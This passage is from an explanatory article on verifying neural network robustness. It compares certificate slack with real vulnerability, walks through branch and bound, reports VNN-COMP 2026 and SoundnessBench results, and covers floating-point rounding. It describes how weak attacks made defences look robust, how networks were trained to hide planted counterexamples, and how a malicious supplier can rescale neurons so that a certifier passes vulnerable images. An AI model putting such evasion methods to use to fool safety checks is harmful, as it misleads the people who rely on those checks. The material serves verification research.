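4. More steps, more averaging and a different loss function reduced it to 11.3%.

Anyone who stopped at an earlier stage would have counted the remaining images as resistant to attack. All the techniques were already known, and the researchers blamed incomplete testing rather than a lack of attack methods.

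For each of these defences, the drop in accuracy gives a minimum value for q. If one attack leaves 80% of images correctly classified and a stronger one leaves 30%, then at least 50 of every 80 images that withstood the first attack were vulnerable. The table also includes a defence that uses a model called Hyperprior to compress and reconstruct each image before classifying it. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested this defence.

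| Defence | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the later attack | Minimum share of survivors that were vulnerable | Later attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, adversarially trained | 80% | 30% | 62% | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 50.0% | 0.16% | 99% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | 61.8% | 10.9% | 82% | Zhang and colleagues |
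| Hyperprior compression | 78.84% | 0.98% | 98% | *Keep It Real* |

For the ensemble defence's 10.9%, an image counted as broken if either of the researchers' two best attacks succeeded. An early sign of trouble in the Hyperprior test was that PGD with full access to the defence left accuracy at 78.84%, while a black-box version with less information reduced it to 48.76%. Other compression models in the same study, which reconstruct more realistic images, lost little accuracy under the adaptive attacks. This may be because they are robust or because the attacks were too weak.

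The nine defences from 2018 had no certificates, but their designers made the same underlying mistake as someone who explains away a failed one. They treated survival under attack as robustness. A sound certificate would have failed on every vulnerable image, and anyone who blamed those failures on a loose bound would have been wrong more often than right.

Assuming such a high q for every model would be equally wrong. Researchers had reason to scrutinise defences with unusual components, and those components often caused the original attacks to fail. Plain adversarial training has a much better record. Athalye and colleagues tried to refute its robustness claims and could not, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as empirically robust, although costly and limited to the kind of attack used in training. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*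 (2023) compared a pool of strong attacks with an exact solver and concluded that such attacks can measure robustness very accurately, though without a guarantee. For an ordinary network and a well-chosen set of attacks, q may therefore be small.

Even without a defence designed to mislead attackers, a network's gradients can fail to guide an attack. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) examined image classifiers trained to read votes, none of which had such a defence. Some were so confident that they output exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the other. In the computer's limited-precision arithmetic, the gradient was then exactly zero and the attack stalled. Changing the attack's loss function solved the problem.

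The effort behind an attack matters too, and automation is making that effort easier to supply. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They also built a benchmark in which language models must break defences on their own, using the published paper and code. In the later conference version, the strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the real-world defences and 87% of a set rewritten as exercises. Language models have improved a lot since then, so 37% is probably well below what they could break now.

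### False alarms

The opposite mistake is to treat a failed certificate as a flaw in the model. The linear certificate failed on every digit for the PGD-trained MNIST network, yet the network was robust on at least 82% of them.

The same experiment contains a second false alarm. Raghunathan and colleagues also tested the network from their earlier paper, whose original certificate allowed an error of up to 35%. Their new relaxation lowered that limit to 20% without changing the weights, so for at least 15% of the digits, the network was already robust and the first proof was too weak to show it. PGD broke 15% of the digits, which left 5% neither certified nor broken.

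A loose certificate can also distort a comparison between models. The linear certificate failed far more often on that network than on a second one of the same size that was trained on a linear certificate. Under the semidefinite certificate, however, both networks had an error of at most 20%, and PGD caused slightly more errors on the second network, 18% against 15%.

Attacks can also cause false alarms if someone runs them incorrectly. The first version of the report on Ensemble Everything Everywhere contained such a mistake. The attack ran in several stages, and the code measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could be ten times the permitted limit. Stanislav Fort, who co-designed the defence, found the bug, and the corrected attack still defeated the defence on most of the images. Zhang and colleagues now recommend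 saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program. A failed certificate is harder to check because it normally comes with no image to inspect.

### When the specification is at fault

Even a real counterexample may not reveal a fault in the model. The definition of robustness requires one label throughout the perturbation ball, but a different label may be correct for some images in the ball.

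With a large enough ε, some certificates must fail. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5, every perturbation ball contains the same uniformly grey image. A classifier can give that image only one label, so it cannot be robust on two digits of different classes. The certificate should therefore fail on at least one of them, and no improvement to the proof or the model would change that.

At smaller values of ε, the problem arises mainly with ambiguous pictures, such as a 0 that could pass for a 6. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, measured how often this happens. They ran αβ-CROWN, a leading verifier, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and counted each counterexample it found as a false positive if the network's new label was visually justified.

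Because people could not inspect thousands of images, the researchers used a panel of other classifiers, nine for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10. A label counted as justified if roughly 30% of the panel assigned it. For the first MNIST network, at ε = 0.03, 48 of 695 counterexamples (6.9%) counted as justified. For the first CIFAR-10 network, 12 of 615 did, or just under 2%.

The researchers then checked these two sets by eye and found that the panel had missed many justified labels. On MNIST, 13 of the 48 labels the panel accepted were wrong, while 44 of the 647 it rejected were reasonable. That makes 79 of the 695 labels justified, or 11.4%, slightly below the 12.86% stated in the paper. On CIFAR-10, the corrected figure was 35 of 615, or 5.7%.

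These inputs complicate the choice between slack and vulnerability. Their worst-case margin is negative, so they count towards q, and a strong enough attack will succeed on them. But a person might give the altered image the same label as the model does. Training the model to keep the original label there would make it insensitive to a visible difference between classes.

One remedy is to change what the verifier has to prove. Afzal and colleagues allowed the first MNIST network to answer with any label that the panel considered reasonable for the original digit. The number of verified digits rose only from 294 to 307 out of 993, and αβ-CROWN still found 682 counterexamples. The researchers inspected these and judged 22 to be visually justified. The other 660 were real errors, which is unsurprising for a network without adversarial training.

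## How can slack be told apart from a real vulnerability?

An undecided input can be settled by raising the certificate's bound above zero or by finding an attack that pushes the margin below zero. A bound that rises but stays negative narrows the range of possible worst-case margins without settling the sign. Attacks take little compute, so most tools run one first and then compute quick bounds. If neither gives an answer, they use branch and bound, which can produce a proof or a counterexample.

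### Branch and bound step by step

The pair of units that illustrated the semidefinite relaxation also shows how branch and bound works. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, let z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and let the margin be

2.2 − z₁ − z₂.

The original input is (0, 0). Since z₁ + z₂ never exceeds 2, the worst-case margin is 0.2 and the input is robust. The triangle relaxation allows a total of 3, which gives a bound of −0.8. The semidefinite relaxation allows 2.41 and gives −0.21, so it fails too. Branch and bound with triangles proceeds as follows:

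1. Both units are unstable. The verifier picks z₁ and creates two cases, one where it is off (x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0) and one where it is on (x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0).
2. In the off case, z₁ is 0 and the triangle allows z₂ to be at most 2. The bound is 0.2, which settles the case.
3. In the on case, z₁ equals x₁ + x₂ exactly, but z₂ can still be as large as (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. The total reaches 3 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, so the bound is still −0.8.
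4. The verifier splits the on case again, this time on z₂. If z₂ is off, the total is x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2. If z₂ is on, the total is 2x₁, which is also at most 2. Both bounds are 0.2.

All three final cases have positive bounds, so the input is certified.

Replacing 2.2 with 1.8 lowers the worst-case margin to −0.2. The case where z₁ is off now has a bound of −0.2, so the verifier splits it on z₂. When z₁ is off and z₂ is on, both units are stable and the margin is 1.8 − x₁ + x₂. A linear program finds its minimum of −0.2 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1. The verifier has not relaxed anything in this case, so that point is a real input that the network misclassifies.

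Every split removes an unstable neuron, so the process must end, but n unstable neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. A good verifier keeps the number down by computing tight bounds and choosing its splits well. αβ-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines several techniques for this, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe:

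- **Adjustable slopes (α-CROWN).** The bound for the small network g was −0.075 with one choice of lower line and 0.05 with another. α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically, using gradient ascent on the bound.
- **Split conditions (β-CROWN).** Each split restricts the inputs, for example to s ≤ 0, and β-CROWN uses this restriction without solving a linear program. Suppose it needs a lower bound on −s, where s would otherwise range from −1 to 1. Ignoring the restriction gives −1. When s ≤ 0, adding βs with β ≥ 0 can only lower the expression, so the minimum of −s + βs is still a valid bound. With β = 1, that minimum is 0, which is exact.
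- **Cutting planes (GCP-CROWN and BICCOS).** These are extra constraints that link several neurons, like the constraint p ≥ q that removed all the slack in g. BICCOS derives such constraints from the branch-and-bound search itself.

For smaller networks, αβ-CROWN can also hand the problem to a mixed-integer solver. Each unstable neuron then gets a switch a that must be 0 or 1. If its input s lies between l and u, its output z satisfies

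z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ ua, z ≤ s − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces z = s, and setting a = 0 forces z = 0, so these constraints describe the ReLU exactly. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, they describe the triangle instead. The solver starts from that relaxed problem and splits it into cases by fixing switches at 0 or 1. It can also find the smallest change to the image that makes a wrong class score as high as the right one. The size of that change is the exact distance at which the network becomes vulnerable.

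### Attacks that search activation patterns

A gradient attack fails on the network f(s) = 0.8 − 15 × ReLU(s − 0.9) unless it starts on the narrow slope above s = 0.9. An attack can avoid this problem by searching over which neurons are on or off. Since f has only one ReLU, there are two cases to check. When the ReLU is off, the margin is 0.8. When it is on, s lies between 0.9 and 1, and a linear program finds the margin of −0.7 at s = 1.

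In a larger network, the attack sets every unstable neuron to on or off. These states define a region of the perturbation ball in which the network is linear, so the attack can compute the lowest margin there exactly. It then changes some of the states and tries another region. A flat stretch between two regions doesn't stop the attack, because it never has to cross it. The attack can also fix only some of the states and use a gradient search to find inputs with a low margin in the larger region that remains.

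The number of patterns grows as quickly as the number of cases in a proof, so the attack needs a way to choose which patterns to search. Branch and bound can help because a case with a positive bound contains no counterexample. The attack can skip that case and concentrate on those with the lowest bounds. In the network with the constant 1.8, for example, the margin is 1.8 throughout the case where z₁ and z₂ are both off, so that case needs no search. A pattern attack that stops early without finding a counterexample proves no more than a failed PGD run. It proves that no counterexample exists only if it has covered or ruled out every pattern.

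### What the time limit leaves open

Konstantin Kaulen, who designed a benchmark for the 2026 competition, measured how often αβ-CROWN, a leading verifier, still fails to reach an answer. He trained six convolutional networks with MTL-IBP, which made them easier to verify than adversarially trained ones. He then ran the verifier on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 (5%) timed out. Those 2,994 checks would take about 35 days if run one after another.

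The table shows Ladner and colleagues' results. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The last column gives the range in which true robust accuracy must lie. Its lower end is certified accuracy, and its upper end counts every timeout as robust.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Timeouts | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255, CNN-7 | 83.54% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
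| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255, wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, CNN-7 | 57.19% | 1.34% | 35.49% to 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 1.32% | 34.60% to 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255, CNN-7 | 41.21% | 2.36% | 27.81% to 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255, wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 4.01% | 28.35% to 32.36% |

At ε = 2/255, the ordinary CNN-7's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide one's. But the wide network has more than twice as many timeouts, so it may be the more robust of the two. If the same share of timed-out inputs is robust in both networks, the wide one is more robust overall when that share exceeds 74%.

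For the competition, Kaulen selected ten images per network, 60 in all. For each network, αβ-CROWN had earlier settled two in under 10 seconds, two in 10 to 100 seconds and three in 100 to 1,000 seconds, and had timed out on the other three. The competition allowed an average of six minutes per image. αβ-CROWN again did best, settling 38 of the 60. Together, the competing tools proved 27 images robust, found adversarial examples for 12 and left 21 undecided. αβ-CROWN had settled 42 of the 60 in the earlier runs, so at least three of the 21 undecided images needed only more time or a different configuration.

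The images that timed out earlier are the most interesting, but the published results don't label them. Within each group of ten, the images appear to run from easy to hard. If so, the last three in each group are the earlier timeouts, 18 in total. The tools found adversarial examples for three of these, proved none robust and left 15 undecided.

These results don't establish that most timeouts are vulnerable, because counterexamples are quicker to find than proofs. For each of the 12 broken images, the fastest tool needed less than 10 seconds, while some proofs took about eight minutes. Tools would therefore tend to settle vulnerable images first, even if most of the other timeouts were robust. The results also can't show which of the two CIFAR-10 networks is more robust.

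One of the 12 counterexamples also shows why it helps to try different attacks. Vibecheck, which came second overall, found it in 4.2 seconds, while αβ-CROWN and the other tools missed it.

### How much turned out to be slack?

In 2019, Salman and colleagues ran an exact solver on one adversarially trained MNIST network, and the results show that slack caused more than half of the fast linear method's failures. The other failures include digits that were vulnerable, digits the network misclassified even without alteration, and any that the solver could not settle in time.

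A similar comparison is possible on larger networks in the 2026 competition, because one entrant was deliberately basic. SuperSimple, also by Kaulen, runs PGD and then two quick linear certificates, without ever splitting a problem into cases. The competition results show whether, and which way, stronger tools decided the images that SuperSimple left undecided.

| Benchmark | Undecided after SuperSimple | Later proved robust | Later broken | Still undecided |
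|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaulen's six networks | 49 of 60 | 27 | 1 | 21 |
| CIFAR-100 | 167 of 200 | 127 | 0 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 165 of 200 | 139 | 4 | 22 |
| Total | 381 of 460 | 293 | 5 | 83 |

The first row combines the results of all the tools. The next two rows use the best-scoring tool on each benchmark, which was αβ-CROWN for CIFAR-100 and Vibecheck for TinyImageNet.

At least 77% of the undecided images were robust, and at least 1.3% were vulnerable. Even if all 83 remaining images were vulnerable, the vulnerable share would be 23%. So for these networks, when both the PGD attack and the quick certificate failed, the reason the certificate failed was usually that the proof was too weak.

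The proportions depend on how the organisers chose the images. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed images that a quick linear certificate could verify, so a larger share of those left were hard to verify. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, so some of its failures may be due to the time limit rather than slack.

Another benchmark in the competition, which uses two small vision transformers, started with images that had survived a much more thorough attack. The designers ran PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts and discarded every image it broke, along with those that a quick certificate could verify. Of the 200 images they kept, αβ-CROWN proved 123 robust, and no tool found a counterexample for any of the 200. ACT, another competitor, reported all 200 as robust, but the competition checks such answers only if another tool produces a counterexample.

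The result can be the opposite on networks with hidden vulnerabilities. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples planted so that PGD is likely to miss them. SuperSimple found counterexamples for none of the benchmark's 60 instances, and Vibecheck found them for 39.

### Networks that are known to be robust

When a verifier times out on an ordinary network, the result doesn't show whether the network is robust. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by building networks that are robust by design. If a verifier fails to certify one of these, the cause must be slack, a search limit, or a fault in the tool rather than a real vulnerability. The paper's framework, VeriStress-GT, includes nine ways to construct such networks.

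One of them generalises the example g. The two units in each pair receive the same signal s but have biases b and c, with b > c, and the network adds ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) to the margin. This difference is never negative, so the margin never falls below a positive constant that the designer chooses. For g, the biases are 0.5 and 0 and the constant is 0.3. A verifier that treats the two units separately can still compute a negative lower bound on the margin, and the error grows as the designer adds pairs.

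The other constructions make verification difficult in different ways:

- **Exclusive pairs.** The inputs to two units always add up to a positive number, such as 0.1 + s and 0.1 − s. At least one unit is therefore always on, but a relaxation may allow both to output 0.
- **Exact radius.** A mixed-integer solver computes the exact distance to the nearest misclassified input. The designer then sets ε between 50% and 99.99% of that distance.
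- **Corners.** The margin is a concave function, so its minimum over the perturbation ball lies at a corner. Checking the corners proves robustness, but many units are unstable and the usual bounds are loose.
- **Constant region.** The first layers send every image in the ball to the same point, so the rest of the network always receives the same input, however large it is.
- **Contracting layers.** Each layer shrinks the effect of any change to the image by at least a fixed factor.
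- **Attention.** Two constructions limit how much the output of an attention layer can change.
- **Polynomials.** The network computes a polynomial, and the designer places the ball just short of a known point on the decision boundary.

Troxell and colleagues generated 225 instances and gave each of five verifiers 600 seconds per instance. The table shows how many instances each verifier proved robust. A dash means the verifier returned no usable result, usually because it did not support the network's operations.

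| Construction | Instances | αβ-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired biases | 46 | 36 | 35 | 36 | 34 | 31 |
| Exclusive pairs | 14 | 13 | 6 | 14 | 2 | – |
| Exact radius | 31 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 19 | 24 |
| Corners | 22 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 12 | – |
| Constant region | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Contracting layers | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Softmax attention | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | – | – |
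| Linear attention | 18 | 18 | 18 | – | – | – |
| Polynomials | 22 | 16 | 11 | 0 | – | – |

αβ-CROWN did best overall, with 193 proofs, but it was not the best on every construction. PyRAT proved all 14 exclusive pairs, on which NeuralSAT managed only 6. NeuralSAT proved 27 of the 31 exact-radius instances, compared with 19 for αβ-CROWN. An input that one verifier leaves undecided may therefore be within reach of another. Three of the verifiers also wrongly reported a few of these robust networks as vulnerable, mostly because of rounding.

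The polynomial labels are less certain than the others. Troxell and colleagues searched the ball for any other part of the decision boundary from 50 random starts and kept the instance if they found none. That search is a kind of attack, and its failure does not prove that the instance is robust. A verifier's failure on any of the 22 polynomial instances could in principle reflect a vulnerability that the search missed. These instances account for 6 of αβ-CROWN's 32 failures.

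### Measuring why a verifier fails

Troxell and colleagues also defined a *difficulty profile*, five measurements that help to explain why a verifier struggles with an instance. The values for g show what each one captures:

| Measurement | What it captures | Value for g |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sampled margin | How close the samples come to a misclassification | 0.3 |
| Relative IBP gap | The distance from the smallest sampled margin to the IBP bound, divided by the size of that margin | (0.3 + 0.7)/0.3, or about 3.3 |
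| Unstable fraction | The share of neurons that IBP cannot show to be always on or always off | 100% |
| Local-region complexity | The logarithm of the number of different slopes among the samples | ln 2, or about 0.69 |
| Effective gradient dimension | The number of input values over which the margin's sensitivity is spread, averaged over the samples | About 0.25 |

The last value is below 1 because the slope of g is zero on three quarters of the interval.

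The profiles suggest that timeouts have different causes. In an older MNIST benchmark of 90 instances, the last 16 had relative IBP gaps of at least 200,000, far above the rest, which suggests that their bounds were loose. In the oval21 benchmark, seven instances that at most two verifiers could certify had effective gradient dimensions above 1,000, so no small set of pixels accounted for the sensitivity. The corner networks had almost no variation in slope, but verifiers still timed out on them as the IBP gap grew. The MNIST instances and the corner networks need tighter bounds, while the oval21 instances may need better ways of choosing splits.

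A difficulty profile cannot distinguish slack from vulnerability when it is unknown whether the network is robust. Its IBP gap measures slack only if the samples include the true worst case. Suppose the samples miss the narrow drop in f. The smallest sampled margin is then 0.8, and the relative gap is (0.8 + 0.7)/0.8, or about 1.9. By this measure f looks easier to certify than g, although f is vulnerable and its IBP bound has no slack.

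### How large a network can verifiers settle?

In the main part of the 2026 competition, αβ-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances, or 94%. That figure somewhat overstates what current tools can do in general, because benchmark designers often choose networks, perturbations and time limits that give those tools a reasonable chance. The results on individual benchmarks show that parameter count alone is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify.

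| Network | Parameters | Instances settled by αβ-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

The perturbations differ widely between benchmarks. Some of the VGG16 instances allow only one pixel to change, so most of the network's neurons remain stable despite its size. The vision transformers have two or three layers, and each pixel value can change by at most ε = 1/255, but attention uses more complicated operations than ReLU, and these are harder to bound.

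Troxell and colleagues separately varied the size of a network and the distance between the input ball and the decision boundary. They ran the verifier αβ-CROWN on polynomial networks with a 300-second limit, using five instances for each setting. As the number of hidden units rose from 50 to 500, αβ-CROWN still proved every instance, in 6 to 8 seconds on average. It proved fewer instances as the ball moved closer to the boundary: all five with a gap of 0.005, four with 0.001, and only one with 0.0001.

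αβ-CROWN also left 12 of the 31 instances unproved on the exact-radius networks, which have only 50 inputs and two hidden layers of at most 100 units each. Any sizeable test set is likely to contain some images whose worst-case margin is close to zero. Better verifiers will reduce the number of undecided inputs, but a few will probably remain even on small networks.

Results also depend on how a network was trained. Kaulen's six networks and the CIFAR-100 networks had a certificate's bound in their training loss. Results can be much worse for networks trained without such a bound, as Mao and colleagues found with their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network.

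Work on language is at an earlier stage. αβ-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances of the competition's sentence benchmark, safeNLP, but the network it verified has only 30 inputs and 128 hidden units. A separate language model turns each sentence into numbers, and the proof does not cover that model.

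## When does a certificate that passes give false reassurance?

A positive bound from a sound method proves that an input is safe, although some safe inputs may fail. This guarantee applies to the mathematical method and may not hold for the software. Programmers can make mistakes when implementing the method, and computers round numbers that the proof treats as exact. Even a flawless proof may concern a property other than the one the user cares about.

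### Networks with hidden counterexamples

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested whether verifiers ever pass vulnerable inputs by training networks with known counterexamples that attacks would miss. The counterexamples had to be hard to find because most verifiers run an attack first, which would find an easy one before the proof code started.

For each network, the researchers generated 20 random inputs and gave each a random label. For ten of them, they also picked a random point at the edge of the perturbation ball to serve as the planted counterexample. Training then had two conflicting goals:

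- **Misclassify the planted points.** The loss stops pushing once the wrong class leads by 0.01, because a larger lead makes the counterexample easier for attacks to find.
- **Resist PGD everywhere else.** Training against only the newest attack tended to undo the network's resistance to earlier ones, so the researchers trained on attacks from up to 300 recent passes through the data.

Both techniques were needed to keep most of the planted points hidden. In tests on four small convolutional set-ups, an average of 5.8 to 10 of the ten points stayed hidden when both were used. Without the cap on the lead, the average was at most 1.2, and with only the newest attack, no points stayed hidden.

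The researchers then attacked the networks with AutoAttack and with 1,000 restarts of PGD, each 5,000 steps long, and discarded every planted point that no longer counted as hidden. That left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. In the two networks they examined more closely, the planted points lay on average only 0.00026 (ε = 0.5) and 0.00073 (ε = 0.2) from the decision boundary. An attack therefore has to land almost exactly on the counterexample to find it.

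### Which verifiers passed vulnerable inputs?

Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on these instances with a limit of 100 seconds each. They tested two versions of Marabou, and ran αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT both with splits on neurons and with splits on the input range. The table shows how many vulnerable inputs each tool wrongly declared robust, for the three kinds of network where this happened. A dash means the tool did not support the network.

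| Verifier | Average pooling (20 inputs) | Tanh (18 inputs) | Vision transformer (20 inputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN, neuron splits | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| αβ-CROWN, input splits | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, neuron splits | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, input splits | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | – |
| Marabou 2023 | 0 | 10 | 19 |
| Marabou 2024 | 0 | 0 | – |

The errors on average-pooling networks came from a single bug in auto_LiRPA, a library that αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a window across the image and outputs the mean of the values inside it. auto_LiRPA computed bounds as if the window always moved by exactly its own width, so it returned wrong bounds, without a warning, when a network used a different step. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in how their tool used an external solver but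 did not find the exact cause.

The zeros in the table are only weak evidence that a tool avoids false proofs, because each comes from a tool that also failed to prove any ordinary inputs (those without planted counterexamples) on that kind of network. The results on plain convolutional and fully connected ReLU networks are more reassuring, because αβ-CROWN proved between 17.5% and 75% of the ordinary inputs, depending on the architecture and the type of split, but none of the 137 vulnerable ones.

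Slack in the bounds can also hide a bug in the verifier. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT by making them shrink the perturbation ball and the ranges computed for each layer. The planted counterexamples lie in the outermost 2% of the ball, so even a small reduction excludes them. Yet on the four networks tested, neither tool certified a vulnerable input until the reduction reached at least 26%. With smaller reductions, the bounds were presumably still too loose to produce a proof within the time limit. This slack protects users from a faulty verifier, but it also makes the fault harder for developers to notice.

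### Why ordinary benchmarks miss these errors

On most benchmarks, nobody knows in advance which inputs are robust. A valid counterexample from another tool proves that a robustness claim is wrong, but if no tool finds one, a false claim looks the same as an impressive proof. The risk is greatest on hard instances, where other tools are least able to check the claim.

Zhou and colleagues recount that at the 2023 competition, Marabou reported every instance of a vision-transformer benchmark as robust, and no competitor could find a counterexample. The organisers later learned that the results were unsound. ACT reported all 200 instances of the 2026 vision-transformer benchmark as robust, but the benchmark's designers warn in the report by Ladner and colleagues that it, too, may not reveal unsound verifiers.

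Agreement between tools is also weaker evidence if they share code. αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT agreed on several false verdicts because both relied on the auto_LiRPA library, which SuperSimple, the baseline from the 2026 competition, also uses.

Networks built from logic problems also have known answers. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark turns 100 random logical formulas into ReLU networks so that a counterexample exists exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. The designer knows which half of the formulas are satisfiable. VeriStress-GT, the collection of networks that are robust by design, complements these tests by exposing numerical problems and a bug that make verifiers report false counterexamples.

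### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that computes with exact real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which have limited digits, so the computer rounds after almost every operation. The result can depend on the order of operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. The exact answer is 1, but standard 64-bit arithmetic cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1 and can round it back to 2⁵³, which makes the answer 0. Subtracting 2⁵³ before adding 1 gives 1.

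Suppose a network's margin is an expression minus 0.5, where the expression equals 1 in exact arithmetic but rounds to 0 on a computer that does the addition first. The exact margin is 0.5 for every input, so a proof of robustness is correct in exact arithmetic. On that computer, however, the margin is −0.5 and the network misclassifies every input. *No Soundness in the Real World* distinguishes theoretical soundness, which concerns the network's exact output, from practical soundness, which concerns the output the deployed network computes. Networks designed to exploit the order or precision of operations misled the verifiers tested in the paper.

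A certificate that passes can give false reassurance because proofs often leave out details of how a computer runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that common file formats for neural networks do not record most of these details, including the type of floating-point number. One of its examples is SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic its output never falls as the input rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does.

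### How much rounding can a certificate absorb?

Rounding can affect both the verifier's calculation and the network's own output. Let r be the bound that the verifier reports and s the slack in the exact version of that bound. Suppose rounding can raise the reported bound by at most e and lower the deployed network's margin by at most d. The exact bound is then at least r − e, the exact worst-case margin is at least r − e + s, and the deployed network's worst-case margin is at least

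r + s − e − d

A pass is therefore safe if r + s is greater than e + d. Suppose the two rounding errors total at most 0.00002. A reported bound of 0.00001 with no slack is not enough, because rounding could account for all of it. With a slack of 0.25, the same bound is safe. However, users rarely know the slack, so they can rely only on the reported bound.

A passing certificate is most likely to give false reassurance on inputs with tiny positive bounds, especially when the verifier is exact and leaves no slack. A looser certificate would fail on many of these inputs.

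Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for errors in this region. For each image, they moved towards the decision boundary in small steps until the prediction changed, then had a verifier check the distance they had reached. A correct verifier should never certify that distance, because the ball of that radius around the image contains a known counterexample. On an ordinary MNIST network with 100 hidden neurons, a mixed-integer solver certified 1,531 of 9,671 such cases (15.8%).

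The researchers chose each distance to be as close to the boundary as possible, so that rate does not apply to typical images at a fixed ε. The rate also depends on how they measured distance, which involves rounding too. For linear classifiers trained on pairs of MNIST digits, they found counterexamples inside the certified distance for up to 23.24% of images when they measured distance with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, but for at most 0.16% when they used a guaranteed upper limit on the distance.

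Jin and colleagues show that subtracting the same constant from every certified distance does not make all certificates safe, because rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers and the number of operations. They constructed a linear classifier for which even subtracting 0.1 was not enough. They recommend *rounded interval arithmetic*, which replaces each number with a range and always rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. With this method, their attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded.

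Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether slack is enough protection in practice. He used a certifier based on Lipschitz constants that calculates in exact arithmetic and has a machine-checked proof of correctness, so only rounding in the networks' own 32-bit arithmetic could cause a false pass. He found false certificates only for specially constructed images close to the decision boundary, and at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the much larger distances researchers normally use, a PGD search over ordinary 8-bit images found no counterexample for any certified test image. The search could have missed some, but the result suggests that rounding is a minor problem for naturally trained networks like these.

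A malicious supplier can make rounding error a serious problem. Murray added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and adjusted the next layer to compensate. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same. But neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so calculations at that scale lose much of the detail in the original signal. The rounding error grew by about six orders of magnitude.

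The manipulated network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier passed 9,549 of the 10,000 images. For 24 of those, Murray found an allowed change to the image that altered the prediction. Manipulating networks for Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, and CIFAR-10 in a similar way produced 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued. These are minimum figures, since the attack may have missed other false certificates.

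Murray's new certifier calculates how far rounding could move the network's outputs anywhere in the perturbation ball, and requires a margin that also covers that movement. It rejected every certificate that the attacks had refuted. It certified slightly fewer images on most networks and noticeably fewer on CIFAR-10, but Murray recovered most of that loss by measuring the network's rounding more precisely before deployment.

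### How VNN-COMP 2026 checks counterexamples

Rounding also makes it harder to settle disagreements between verifiers. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware. They published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one that accepted a counterexample if it missed the required violation by at most 0.000001.

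A tolerance creates a problem of its own because it changes what the verifier has to prove. One tool could correctly prove the original property while another correctly found a counterexample to the relaxed version. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues introduced stricter rules:

- The input must lie exactly within the permitted range.
- The organisers run the network themselves, using fixed software versions on a processor, and ignore any output that the tool supplied.
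- If the network's output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and overrules any tool that reported the input as robust.
- If the output violates the property only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool receives full points, but its counterexample cannot be used against other tools.

These rules make the results repeatable, but the reference run also rounds, so a different computer might still give a different answer for an input extremely close to the boundary.

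The competition report lists 1,135 results under "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. The list could therefore include cases where a tool correctly recognised a vulnerable input but did not supply a valid counterexample.

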